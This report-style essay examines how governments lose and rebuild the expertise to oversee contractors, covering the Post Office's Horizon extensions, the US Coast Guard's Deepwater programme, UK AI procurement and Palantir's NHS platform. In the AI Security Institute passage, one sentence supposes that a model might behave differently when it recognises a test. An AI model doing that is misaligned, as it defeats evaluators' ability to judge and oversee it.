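The Post Office first tried to move the system out of Fujitsu's data centres and onto Amazon's cloud. The Stack reported that this failed despite help from Accenture. In *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023), the Post Office admitted to "fundamental technical challenges" that it could not overcome at a reasonable cost. It returned to Fujitsu's data centres and then had to pay to refresh their ageing equipment, according to its *Extension of the Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services*.

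The second attempt was an in-house successor called New Branch IT (NBIT). It was supposed to be ready by March 2024 at an initial cost of £200 million, but estimates later rose to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. Serious delays were apparent by October 2023. The Post Office eventually abandoned the project and returned to outside suppliers, with a plan worth £492 million including tax, as TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reported.

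The failure of NBIT suggests that a buyer cannot simply take its work back. The Post Office had relied on Fujitsu to build and run its main system for more than 20 years, then tried to produce a replacement in about three. Lack of practice is a plausible reason for the failure, though big IT projects also go wrong at organisations with plenty of engineers.

Each setback led to another deal with Fujitsu. UKAuthority's *Post Office to retain Horizon until March 2024* gives the value of the first extension in this table, and the Post Office's notices give the others.

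| Agreed | What it covered | Until | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Horizon services | March 2024, with an optional extra year | £42.5 million |
| April 2023 | Data centres and network | March 2024 | £16.5 million |
| November 2023 | Data centres and network, with new equipment | March 2025 | About £36 million |
| November 2024 | Horizon services, with upgrades | March 2026 | £63 million |
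| November 2025 | Horizon services, with upgrades | March 2027 | £41 million |

The law allowed the Post Office to extend the contract without a competition if changing supplier was impractical for technical or economic reasons and the increase was below half of the original contract's value. In the most recent of these notices, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (November 2025), the Post Office argued that Horizon was too complex and outdated to hand over quickly, that it combined five systems in one, and that a change would risk losing know-how. This was probably true, but it means that extensions became easier to justify as the lock-in got worse.

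The limit did little to restrain the total. The 2025 extension added only 4.8% to the contract's original value of about £847 million, but by then its total value had reached £2.48 billion, almost three times the original. The later figure allows for inflation and additional work over more than 25 years, so it does not measure overspending.

The Post Office now plans to replace Fujitsu and Horizon in separate steps. In May 2026 it chose Accenture to take over the existing system and build the back end of its replacement. It chose an American company, OneView Commerce, to supply the new tills. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported the last of the delays to the OneView contract at the end of June. By August both contracts were in place, along with a third, with Escher, for software.

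Accenture's first job is to take over the daily running of Horizon. The Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* describes this as a transfer of "the knowledge, ways of working and key people" from Fujitsu. The tax authority changed suppliers in much the same way in 2004, which kept the service running but left the knowledge outside government. The Post Office already shows some sign of a new dependence on Accenture. In a separate notice, it justified giving Accenture a contract for other IT services without a competition by saying that "only Accenture could do this work" safely while the Post Office prepared to hold one.

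In autumn 2026 the Post Office agreed dates for a handover in summer 2027 that would end Fujitsu's contract after 28 years. The existing extension runs out in March 2027, and the Post Office had warned that it might need another 6 to 12 months. The Mirror reported in November that Fujitsu was expected to receive another £24.8 million.

Horizon will stay in branches for longer because the Post Office plans to introduce the new tills in phases. In the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, Escher's chief executive promised that Post Office teams would be able to design, test and launch new counter transactions themselves. This is a supplier's sales pitch, but if it proves true, some of the Post Office's own staff will at last get regular practice with the software its branches depend on.

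## The US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme: handing over the buyer's role and taking it back

In June 2002 the US Coast Guard hired a company to modernise or replace its ocean-going fleet. The Deepwater programme covered more than 90 cutters (the Coast Guard's larger vessels), 200 aircraft, and the communications equipment that linked them. It was the largest purchase in the Coast Guard's history and was expected to cost $17 billion over 30 years.

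The company, Integrated Coast Guard Systems (ICGS), was a joint venture of the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. It acted as a lead systems integrator, a prime contractor that also helps decide what is bought and whether it meets the need. The contract itself gave ICGS much of the buyer's role, which the Coast Guard decided to take back five years later. Britain's tax authority, by contrast, lost control of its systems' design over several years of outsourcing.

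### Why the Coast Guard wanted an integrator

The Coast Guard traditionally replaced each class of ship or aircraft through a separate purchase. For Deepwater, it described the results it wanted and asked industry to propose a whole fleet that would work together. Three teams of companies competed between 1998 and 2001. The winning team's proposal determined which ships and aircraft the Coast Guard would get.

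According to *Contract Management* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a Coast Guard official said the agency had hired an integrator to choose suppliers because it lacked the expertise to do so itself. The concern was reasonable, because an agency that renews its fleet once in a generation has little reason to employ hundreds of people who know how to design one. But the same lack of expertise would make it hard for the Coast Guard to judge the integrator's work. GAO had called the plan "risky" in 2001 and found little evidence that the Coast Guard had analysed its dangers.

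### Companies that could buy from themselves

ICGS did very little of the work itself. By September 2003 the Coast Guard had placed orders worth $596 million with it. ICGS kept $9 million for administration and passed the rest to its two owners, $393 million to Lockheed Martin and $194 million to Northrop Grumman.

Each owner then decided whether to supply a ship, aircraft or radio system itself, hold a competition, or pick another firm without one. Together they kept about 45% of the money for themselves and their subsidiaries. They didn't have to tell the Coast Guard before deciding to keep work for themselves. A Lockheed Martin document encouraged competition but did not require it.

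A company may well be the best supplier of its own radios, so the 45% does not prove that the Coast Guard overpaid. But the Coast Guard had no way to find out whether it had. It had not measured how much competition there was, and GAO called its attitude to these decisions "hands-off". By Milward's count, an outside shipyard working for one of the owners was three steps away from the Coast Guard, which would sail the ships the yard built.

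### Too few people to check the work

The Coast Guard still had to supervise ICGS, and did so mainly through 31 teams that combined its own staff with the contractors'. Members often worked in different cities, and in many cases fewer than half attended a meeting. For 27 of the teams, the Coast Guard did not approve the document setting out their authority until after the contract's first year.

The programme office estimated that it needed 264 staff in 2004. It had funding for 224 and had filled 209 of the posts. The Coast Guard had not requested enough money to close the gap, and its officials did not explain why when the auditors asked.

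The Coast Guard also kept losing the people it had. Military staff changed jobs every three or four years, so an officer might leave soon after learning how the programme worked. The Coast Guard had planned a post in which a successor could train for a year before taking over, but did not fund it. These moves were a planned part of Coast Guard careers, whereas British Energy lost its experts because it was cutting jobs.

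The first annual review of ICGS shows how this weakened the Coast Guard's judgement. ICGS could earn a bonus of up to $4.6 million, based on vague factors such as "innovation" and "flexibility". The specialist who monitored the design and delivery of ships sent in comments, but the reviewers left them out of the scores, and he learned this only when the auditors spoke to him. Another specialist had given only verbal ratings, which a member of the review board converted into numbers without telling him. Although the programme manager had written that overall management needed "substantial improvement", the Coast Guard gave ICGS a score of 87% and a $4 million bonus.

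The Coast Guard also planned to judge whether ICGS was keeping down the lifetime cost of the fleet. Its original benchmark was the estimated cost of replacing the ships and aircraft in the traditional way. By 2004 the Coast Guard was instead using ICGS's own forecast of almost $71 billion, plus 10%. ICGS could therefore have met the target even if the traditional approach would have been much cheaper.

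Replacing ICGS would also have been difficult. The contract let the Coast Guard leave after five years, but the fleet plan was ICGS's own, so a new integrator would have meant a new plan. Officials told GAO that a switch was not realistic, and the Coast Guard was only starting to review an exit plan that ICGS had written.

### The 123-foot patrol boats

The first ships to arrive were converted patrol boats the Coast Guard already owned. The plan was to lengthen 49 of them from 110 to 123 feet and add a stern ramp, a new superstructure and better electronics. They would fill in until a new class, the Fast Response Cutter, was ready.

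In December 1998, long before the Coast Guard chose an integrator, Lockheed Martin and two shipbuilding groups signed an agreement to work together that included the conversion. ICGS officials later gave the conversion as an example of how well their approach to competition worked.

Under the contract, ICGS was responsible for the added 13 feet and the other modifications, while the Coast Guard remained responsible for the engine and the original 110 feet. A hull bends as a single structure, so this division must have made it harder to say who was at fault when something went wrong. The Coast Guard also found unexpectedly severe corrosion in 22 of the 110-foot boats.

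The converted hulls began to deform, and some were breached. The Coast Guard first restricted how the boats could operate, which made them much less useful, and moved all eight finished boats to Key West, Florida. The hulls kept deforming. On 30 November 2006 the Coast Guard withdrew all eight from service, according to *110'/123' Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which had included the Coast Guard since 2003.

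The Coast Guard lost patrol hours as a result, especially around Florida, and GAO reported that the service had to find other ways to make them up. GAO also found that the permanent replacement, the Fast Response Cutter, was not ready because the Coast Guard had suspended design work on it that February over risks in the design.

### How the contractor certified its own work

The inspector general was investigating a different problem with the same boats. In February 2006, someone had complained to the department's hotline about the boats' electronics after trying for two and a half years to make the contractor follow the contract. The inspector general upheld two of the four complaints.

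One concerned cables. The contract required any new cable to be "low smoke", because the plastic coating on ordinary cable gives off toxic fumes and dense smoke in a fire. The contractor installed about 85 cables per boat that did not meet this requirement. In May 2004 it asked permission to use them, and the Coast Guard agreed that December, after it had already accepted several boats. The Coast Guard never established how flammable or toxic the cables were.

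The other concerned equipment mounted outside, such as antennas, which had to survive extreme weather. The contractor certified that this equipment met the standard, but 30 components on each patrol boat, and 12 on the small boat it carried, either failed to meet it or had not been tested against it.

In its paperwork for the first boat, the Matagorda, the contractor stated that no weather requirements applied and that certification was "not really beneficial". The same paperwork cited a military standard with weather limits. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, the Coast Guard would have noticed the problem if it had reviewed the paperwork. It learned of the problem only in July 2005, after accepting seven of the eight boats.

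In August 2006 the contractor asked the Coast Guard to waive the requirement, arguing that the boats would probably never face such weather. The argument was more plausible now that the boats were all in Florida, but the Coast Guard had meant to use them on the Atlantic, Pacific and Gulf coasts, and had sent them to Key West only because of their structural problems.

By then the Coast Guard had to choose between taking the boats out of service for repairs, when it was already short of patrol boats, and keeping equipment that might fail in a storm. If an engineer had questioned the paperwork for the Matagorda in 2004, the Coast Guard could have avoided much of this trouble.

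The two complaints that the inspector general did not uphold show that even a better inspector cannot reject equipment for a weakness that the specification allows. The boats' security cameras left gaps in coverage, but the contract required only a video surveillance system, without specifying how many cameras it needed or what they should see. Some cable had less durable shielding than government guidance recommended, but the contract required only "shielded" cable. Tests found that this cable did not leak secret signals, and the Coast Guard said it was satisfied with the cameras.

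These findings are strong evidence that nobody at the Coast Guard was reading what the contractor signed, but they don't explain why the hulls failed. The inspector general treated the hulls as a separate matter, and an experienced buyer might also have chosen to lengthen old boats. The problems also didn't affect the whole programme, since GAO found that the first ship or aircraft was on or ahead of schedule in seven of ten classes.

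### Taking the role back

In April 2007 the head of the Coast Guard, Admiral Thad Allen, announced that the service would take over as lead systems integrator. According to GAO's *Coast Guard*, testimony to Congress two years later, he acknowledged that the service had relied too heavily on contractors "to do the work of government". From then on, the Coast Guard would put work on individual ships and aircraft out to competition.

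The Coast Guard did not have enough people to take back the buyer's role straight away. Washington Technology's *GAO* (2007) reported in June that a lack of procurement staff was still holding the Coast Guard back, and that it would keep using ICGS for some functions. It also made more use of outside reviewers. These were sensible measures, though for a time the Coast Guard still depended partly on the company it was replacing.

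The Coast Guard also confirmed its chief engineer as the technical authority for its purchases. This was probably as important as the hiring, because the ship specialist whose comments went missing in 2003 had the relevant knowledge but no power to make anyone use it.

The Blueprint for Acquisition Reform set out how the Coast Guard would reorganise its purchasing staff. The inspector general, Richard Skinner, told Congress in May 2007 that Allen had been very responsive and that the changes should improve results if the Coast Guard carried them out in full, but that his office still saw challenges in the reorganisation (Skinner, 2007).

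Becoming an intelligent customer took the Coast Guard years. More than two years after Allen's announcement, GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009) stated in its title that the agency "lags in applying its disciplined acquisition approach". Congress did not give the Coast Guard power to appoint people directly to certain purchasing jobs until October 2010. Four years after the announcement, GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011) recognised several improvements but still found room for more.

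### What Congress now forbids

In 2010 Congress banned the Coast Guard from using a private company as a lead systems integrator, with some exceptions. It removed the exceptions in 2012. The ban and several related rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 14—Coast Guard*, and most of them address specific failures of Deepwater.

| Deepwater practice | Rule in the U.S. Code |
| --- | --- |
| A private company acted as lead systems integrator | The Coast Guard may not use one |
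| The integrator's owners could give work to their own subsidiaries | Main contractors may not have a financial interest in lower-level suppliers, unless the supplier won a fair competition or another exception applies |
| The contractor certified its own compliance | The Coast Guard or an independent third party must certify the finished product |
| The bonus review ignored the ship specialist's comments | Performance ratings must take account of all the work |
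| Mixed teams managed the work | Coast Guard staff must chair the teams |

The rules on certification and ratings apply to anything that costs at least $10 million and is expected to last at least ten years. The Coast Guard must also keep the authority to set technical requirements for these purchases.

The ban still stands. Congress added a definition of "lead systems integrator" in 2025, according to the April 2026 copy of the law in PolicyRisk's *§1105 Prohibition on Use of Lead Systems Integrators*. The definition should make it harder to avoid the ban by calling the contractor something else.

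The law cannot supply the staff, however. Certifying a ship properly takes an engineer, and an agency without one could hire an independent firm each time and learn very little. The power to appoint purchasing staff directly would have helped, but Congress repealed it in January 2021.

### The federal policy on "critical functions"

The wider government was also worried about relying too much on contractors. In September 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office that sets purchasing policy, issued *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). A correction in the Federal Register the next year, *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012), clarified that the letter covered defence agencies as well as civilian ones.

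Under the letter, only federal employees may perform "inherently governmental" functions, which are those too closely tied to the public interest to contract out. Examples include commanding troops, deciding what the government will buy, and accepting or rejecting what a contractor delivers.

A "critical function" is one that an agency needs in order to carry out its mission and stay in control of it. Contractors may do this work only if the agency keeps "sufficient internal capability", meaning enough trained and experienced employees to understand its requirements, work out alternatives and oversee the contractor. If the contractor defaults, the agency must be able to continue the work with its own staff, another contractor, or both. These conditions come very close to requiring that an agency be able to specify the work, judge it and replace the contractor.

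Deepwater shows why the first category is not enough. The Coast Guard had kept the formal power to accept or reject the patrol boats, but it accepted boats whose paperwork it had not reviewed. The letter warns against letting a contractor's work come so close to the final decision that officials have no real choice left. But contractors may still draft specifications and carry out inspections, so the official who signs must know enough to disagree with them.

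About 30,000 people sent the office a form letter asking it to treat critical functions as inherently governmental, which would have barred contractors from performing them. The office declined. Its more flexible rule seems right, since many agencies could not staff all such work themselves, but it leaves each agency to judge its own capacity. The policy letter sets no minimum number of staff and creates no legally enforceable rights. A British nuclear operator faces a stricter rule, because a regulator can inspect its expertise and stop it from cutting staff.

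The ban on contracting out inherently governmental work is still in force. As of March 2026, it appears in *Subpart 7.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (2026) also treats the office's definition of such work as current.

Critical functions are in a weaker position. The 2011 letter has no expiry date, and its policies were meant to go into the purchasing rules. But the government is now rewriting those rules, and the relevant part of the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, does not mention critical functions, though it directs agency heads to manage every contract well enough to keep "effective official control". The SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small businesses within the government, invited comments on the formal proposal until July 2026.

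The Pentagon has moved further from the letter. In April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, its deputy head wrote that all functions that are not inherently governmental "should be prioritized for privatization". Critical functions are often in this group. A department could follow that instruction and still keep enough experts to oversee the work, but only with deliberate effort.

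### What the regained expertise did not fix

Cost problems and delays continued on later ships, including the Offshore Patrol Cutter, a larger vessel that the Coast Guard bought after taking back the integrator's role. A critic could reasonably question what the rebuilding had achieved.

The programme's total cost rose from $17 billion in 2004 to a baseline of $24.2 billion in 2007, but the Coast Guard had revised its plans in between, so the increase does not settle the question. Nobody can say what the later ships would have cost if ICGS had stayed in charge.

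The changes gave the Coast Guard more control. It could buy one ship without committing to a whole fleet plan, and a contractor could no longer certify its own work on a major purchase. Congress also required any contract for the Offshore Patrol Cutter to state how long the ship should last, how far and fast it should go, and how much wear its structure should withstand. The last requirement was especially welcome after the patrol boats' structural problems.

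None of this makes a ship easy to build. A good engineer can see that a design is unfinished or a shipyard is falling behind, but the Coast Guard may have no other shipyard to turn to, an example of the imperfect markets Kettl describes. Managers can also ignore good advice because they want the ship soon.

The Coast Guard may not have enough experts, either. Several GAO reports between 2010 and 2022 found that it had not adequately worked out how many staff it needed, a weakness it shared with British Energy (Maritime Reporter, 2024). These reports covered the whole service, so they don't show that purchasing was especially short of people. More recently, a GAO director told Congress that the Coast Guard had made progress but still had no plan to check whether its current efforts were working (WorkBoat, *Auditors Coast Guard modernization push still falling short*).

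## The British government as a buyer of AI

British public bodies awarded about 520 AI contracts in 2025, worth almost £1.2 billion. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* reports £1.17 billion for 521 contracts, twice the previous year's spending, but cites no source. Its figures almost certainly come from Tussell, a company that sells data on government contracts. *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) gives Tussell's latest totals as £1.18 billion for 520 contracts in 2025, and £582 million in 2024.

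Tussell searches contract titles and descriptions for words connected with AI, including product and company names. It admits that deciding what counts as AI is "highly subjective". The search picks up some contracts that few people would call AI. The largest contract since 2018 is for a £1 billion supercomputer that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, ordered from Microsoft, and the fourth-largest supplier is Hochtief, a construction company.

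The search also misses a lot of AI. The Open Contracting Partnership spoke to more than fifty practitioners and experts in several countries for *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* and found that public bodies often get AI through free pilots, academic partnerships and new features in software they already use, so there is no AI contract to count.

Computing's *UK government has awarded £573m in AI contracts this year* points out that some of these deals run for several years, so £1.17 billion is not what the government spent in 2025. Tussell's totals are better evidence of the trend, rising from £124 million in 2022 to more than £1.5 billion in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Even so, Horton (2025), *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend*, reports that AI was still only a fraction of the public sector's IT contracts.

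Excluding the Met Office's supercomputer, Palantir has won more of this work since 2018 than any other company, with contracts worth £670 million. The consultancy KPMG is second with £320 million. American firms have won £2.28 billion and British firms just under £2.2 billion.

### Partnerships and contracts

In 2025 the government also formed a partnership with OpenAI. According to Computing, OpenAI would invest in Britain and the government would bring the company's technology into public services, but neither side disclosed the financial terms. Governments usually make such agreements through a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side intends to do but isn't binding, so a department doesn't have to buy anything and can't enforce the memorandum if the technology disappoints.

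A memorandum may still affect later purchases. Officials who have spent a year trying out one company's models will probably have those models in mind when they write their next specification.

A binding contract can be small. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed a one-year contract with OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models through a single connection. The contract cost £104,000 before tax, and the department awarded it without a competition because it was below the legal threshold. Software written for such a service can often switch to a rival model with a small change, so this contract may have left the department freer to switch developers than some far larger contracts would.

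### What the auditors told departments

In *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (January 2025), the National Audit Office told departments to strengthen their "intelligent client function". It found that departments often hurried to sign contracts before they fully understood what they needed. Many had their own digital experts, but commercial staff did not always consult them at the right time. After signing, departments gave too little attention to the value they were getting.

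The auditors also criticised departments for relying on short contracts to avoid lock-in. Departments like these contracts because they can hold a new competition every few years, but the auditors thought this rested on a simplistic belief that one supplier can easily replace another. Switching is expensive and disruptive, especially when the supplier runs the software itself and rents it out. A short contract is of limited help if switching takes, for example, two of its three years.

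Few senior decision-makers had first-hand experience of digital business, and the government's central commercial staff lacked some of the necessary digital skills. The Government Digital Service, which leads on digital policy, had no formal responsibility for purchasing and lacked the resources to do much more of it. The auditors asked the centre of government to decide who should be responsible for solving these problems.

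This was still unsettled 17 months later, in June 2026, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for an urgent review of the Government Digital Service's remit and for a Cabinet-level minister to drive digital reform (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The committee also said that the disruption of moving the service to a new department had "hamstrung" its work.

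The National Audit Office also noticed that the government struggles to recruit and keep specialists, yet dislikes paying for contractors and consultants. It must recruit and keep more specialists, accept paying for outside help, or attempt less.

Pay is part of the problem. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Danny Beales said that an NHS data engineer earned about £49,000, compared with £70,000 to £100,000 for some private-sector jobs. Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data and analytics, replied that £49,000 was an entry-level salary and that engineers in his team earned up to £90,000. So the gap is probably smaller than Beales suggested, at least in the national team.

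### The NHS Federated Data Platform

A hospital may keep its waiting lists, theatre schedules and bed records in separate systems. The Federated Data Platform connects these systems and lets staff see the data in one place. Tussell counts it as an AI contract, though it mainly joins up data that hospitals use to run their services.

NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir, an American data company that also works for armed forces. The other members were Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. By June 2026, 139 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) were using the platform, according to the health minister Preet Kaur Gill.

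Some people oppose the platform for reasons unrelated to its quality, including Palantir's military work and the views of its founders. These objections matter for public trust, but they would apply even if the product worked perfectly and the NHS could stop using it at any time.

### Who specified it

NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes the platform as "designed by the NHS for the NHS". But Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the Health and Social Care Committee that NHS staff would have supplied much of the knowledge of how health care works, while Palantir's engineers mapped it into the company's own format.

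The NHS did much of the work itself. Tom Bartlett, a former deputy director of data engineering at NHS England, led the 150-person team that built the platform, according to the introduction to his *Inside FDP*. Neither the Post Office nor the tax authority had a similar team when its supplier built its main systems.

Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, questioned whether NHS England had been clear about its aim. He represented a network of NHS data leaders who had asked what the platform was for. If the aim was to let different systems exchange data, NHS England could have set common standards and let local bodies choose their own software. Instead it had bought a single off-the-shelf product that did everything.

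Hennessy said the system Greater Manchester's health board already used could match anything in the Palantir platform and also included data from family doctors and social care. But hospitals in the area use some of the platform's tools. Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer for the health department and NHS England, said most hospitals had nothing as good as the platform.

These accounts are compatible. Hennessy agreed that hospitals relying on spreadsheets and paper had benefited, and a ready-made product would help them more than a list of standards. But NHS England's October 2025 guidance said all trusts "should" use the platform, including those with good systems. Officials later explained that this was not an order.

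Hennessy and Shadbolt both praised one part of the specification, the "canonical data model". This is an agreed way for every hospital to record patients, beds, dates and so on. If the model really is free of Palantir's own technology, it will be useful to whichever company runs the platform next.

### Does it get patients treated sooner?

NHS England publishes quarterly figures on how many organisations use the platform and what they gain. In April 2026 a minister said the platform had beaten every target since its launch, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). In July 2025 the government's own project reviewers had rated it "Green", meaning on track, a rating only 14% of major programmes received.

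Bhayat told the committee that 117 of England's 134 acute hospital trusts (87%) were getting benefits from the platform by the end of March 2026, against a target of 85%. Thompson treated the number of trusts that had signed up as evidence that they wanted the platform, but this evidence is weaker because the guidance had told them to sign up.

It is much harder to know what would have happened without the platform. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, told the committee that only a proper evaluation could separate the platform's effects from those of other improvements. Hennessy explained that better software can shorten a waiting list by finding people who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it. This is worth doing, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone else on the list sees a doctor sooner.

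The hearing showed how easily the figures could be confused. Two MPs cited that morning's Financial Times about Chelsea and Westminster, the trust that officials often use as an example. One said that its outpatient waiting list had fallen by 84%, and the other said that the trust had received 84% of the platform's benefits. Nobody on the panel corrected either claim.

In August, *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'* (Koopman, 2026) reported NHS figures showing that the hospital tool had cut delays by up to 28%. That figure is the best result, so it doesn't show how much delays fell at a typical hospital.

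NHS England has paid Imperial College London for an independent evaluation. The contract is worth £700,000, according to Stotles' *Palantir NHS contract*, or about 0.2% of the maximum value of the platform contract. But NHS England awarded the evaluation contract only in February 2026, almost two years after the work began, and the final report is not due until 2029.

An MP suspected that officials had already decided to keep Palantir, because the evaluation's results would arrive after the decision was made. Bhayat denied this and said that an evaluation had been part of the plan from the beginning. Scobie thought the contract had simply taken longer to award than expected. The platform's effect would have been far easier to measure earlier, by comparing hospitals that had adopted it with similar ones that were still waiting, but by 2026 most acute trusts had it.

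NHS England has been better at checking what Palantir's engineers can see. It logs their access to identifiable patient data, sets time limits on it and has a separate internal team audit the logs. The Post Office could have avoided a great deal of harm by watching Fujitsu as closely. But NHS England's privacy assessment wrongly implied that only its own staff had this access. The minister apologised and said the description had been wrong but the access had not changed. The auditors also work for NHS England, so outsiders such as the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data, have to rely on NHS England to catch its own mistakes.

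### What the NHS would take with it

NHS England owns whatever it commissions under the contract, including the data model and the tools its own staff have built. It can export its data at any time. Palantir may not sell the data or use it to train AI models. But Palantir owns Foundry, the commercial software the platform runs on.

Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault where each hospital has a deposit box. The bank provides tools for making things inside the vault. A hospital that moves to another bank can take its things but must leave the tools behind, and may not fully understand how they worked. He thought hospitals that had very little software before the platform were now the most likely to become locked in.

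Martin Wrigley, an MP who had read the contract, said it also assigned "know-how" to Palantir, which he had never seen in a contract. Shadbolt said the supplier would have learned a huge amount about how hospitals work and which questions they ask of their data. He urged the NHS to make sure its data model contained none of the company's intellectual property, and to get a warranty saying so.

NHS England lists several other protections against lock-in. It committed to only three years at first, and its patient records remain in separate systems. It has also opened a "Solution Exchange" where other companies can offer applications for the platform. Shadbolt doubted that a newcomer could yet use the exchange to compete with Palantir's own products. Even if a newcomer could, its application would still run on Foundry, so the exchange creates some competition between applications but none for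 the platform.

### The decision to stay until 2029

The first term of Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform ends in March 2027. Politicians and journalists often refer to a "break clause" at that point, but Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that this is only the option not to extend. The government could extend the contract by two years, and then by one year at a time, twice. To let it lapse, the government had to tell Palantir by December 2026.

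The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to leave Palantir's NHS contract and replace the platform with an in-house system or one from a British company. In July the Health and Social Care Committee also asked for an alternative by the spring, as Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* reported. Palantir's British head, Louis Mosley, had already warned that leaving would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health News' *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026).

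On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would continue until March 2029 and then end. The government's reason for the extension was continuity of care, according to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and promised that the next contract would emphasise open standards. He did not say whether Palantir could bid for it. Palantir called the decision good news for patients.

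By then it was too late to choose a successor before March. NHS England's original procurement had taken more than 15 months, so a new one would have had to begin by the end of 2025, before the evaluation contract existed. NHS England had the right to leave the main contract after three years, but a smooth exit would have required officials to start preparing less than two years in.

The contract obliges Palantir to help with a handover for up to 24 months after it ends, as the campaign group Foxglove pointed out in Hegarty (2026), *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*. Ministers could therefore have let the contract end and used this period to find a replacement.

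Palantir might have stayed until March 2029 whether the government extended the contract or ended it. Ending it would have committed the government to leaving and forced it to start the exit at once. An extension lets NHS England keep improving the platform, whereas Thompson said that during an exit it would have to stop development so that the new system could catch up. That is a fair argument for waiting, but NHS England will face the same interruption if Palantir loses the next competition, and it will probably affect more hospitals.

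The new timetable is also tight. The competition is due to start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months, so it can't finish much before January 2029. That would leave three months at most for the handover. The tax authority's main handover from EDS took six months, even though almost all the supplier's staff moved across. NHS England will probably need to use the handover period in the contract or get another extension.

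### Planning an exit before choosing a successor

At the June hearing the committee's chair, Layla Moran, asked whether NHS England had a programme of work to prepare for leaving. The minister said yes. Bhayat explained that this programme was the contract review, which would consider how to exit. Thompson added that nobody could work out the risks properly until a competition had produced a winner.

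A coalition that includes the Doctors' Association UK (DAUK) wants an exit plan now, according to DAUK's *Palantir* (2026). NHS England could already list which hospital processes rely on Foundry's tools, who understands them, and how staff would cope if the tools stopped working, although Thompson is right that some details depend on the new supplier. A British nuclear operator must make this kind of assessment of any contractor it depends on. The Inland Revenue agreed its exit terms with EDS more than a year before it chose a successor.

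Such a plan needs experienced staff. NHS England says its own employees operate and maintain the platform's core services and develop many of the national tools. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that NHS England had greatly expanded its in-house engineering, according to Westminster Brief's *NHS* (2026).

However, the government has been cutting the organisations that employ these people. It told the boards that plan local health services to halve their costs or staff, and NHS England is merging with the health department. Hennessy said that data experts the NHS needed had left through voluntary redundancy. Bhayat said there would "absolutely be fewer people" on the digital staff than when the contract began. The minister did not have figures for the local boards and could not say how many would remain after the merger.

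British Energy made the same mistake when it let experts go without working out which ones it needed. The NHS still has a strong national team, so it is in a much better position than the Post Office was. But a smaller staff will have to run the platform, hold the next competition and manage a handover at about the same time.

### Engineers and testers inside government

Some parts of the British government can judge AI very well. The AI Security Institute, a state body, tests the most advanced models itself instead of relying on what their developers report. For example, its staff test whether a model can break into simulated company networks.

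A simulation can't fully reproduce a real company, where staff might notice an intruder and respond. But the Institute can still form its own view of a leading model. Its staff would also have a good answer to the nuclear inspectors' question about when they last did the work themselves.

However, knowing how dangerous a model is isn't enough to decide whether to buy it. A department that wants software to sort benefit claims needs to know how often it makes mistakes on real claims, whether the price is fair, and how hard it would be to stop using the supplier. The Institute's cyber tests don't cover any of this, but a department could use similar methods. It could give a model realistic cases, run it many times and study the failures, though the results would be reliable only if the model didn't behave differently when it recognised a test.

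The Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools in-house, is closer to what most departments need. An engineer who has built a tool for summarising documents knows roughly how long the work takes and where the tool tends to go wrong. That engineer could tell a department when a supplier's price is far too high, or when the department could do the job itself.

It is unclear how often this knowledge reaches the officials who sign contracts. The National Audit Office found that commercial staff don't always consult the digital experts in their own department, and they are probably even less likely to consult experts in another one. An official buying a case-management system may not think of it as an AI purchase, especially if the AI arrives in an update two years later.

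According to Piggott, the 2026 Autumn Budget included £35 million to set up GovAI, which is meant to help departments develop and buy AI. That is about 2% of the value of the AI contracts public bodies had awarded by October that year. GovAI could still do a lot of good if it gets experienced engineers to read the largest specifications before departments invite bids.

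## US federal agencies as buyers of AI

US federal agencies more than doubled their reported uses of AI between 2023 and 2024. The best evidence on how they buy it comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), based on an 18-month audit. GAO interviewed officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use.

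GAO's auditors also examined 13 purchases, with at least one from every agency except Commerce. They read 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, for products including facial matching at airports and a chatbot for the Air Force. GAO picked the purchases for their variety, so they don't show how common any problem is across the government.

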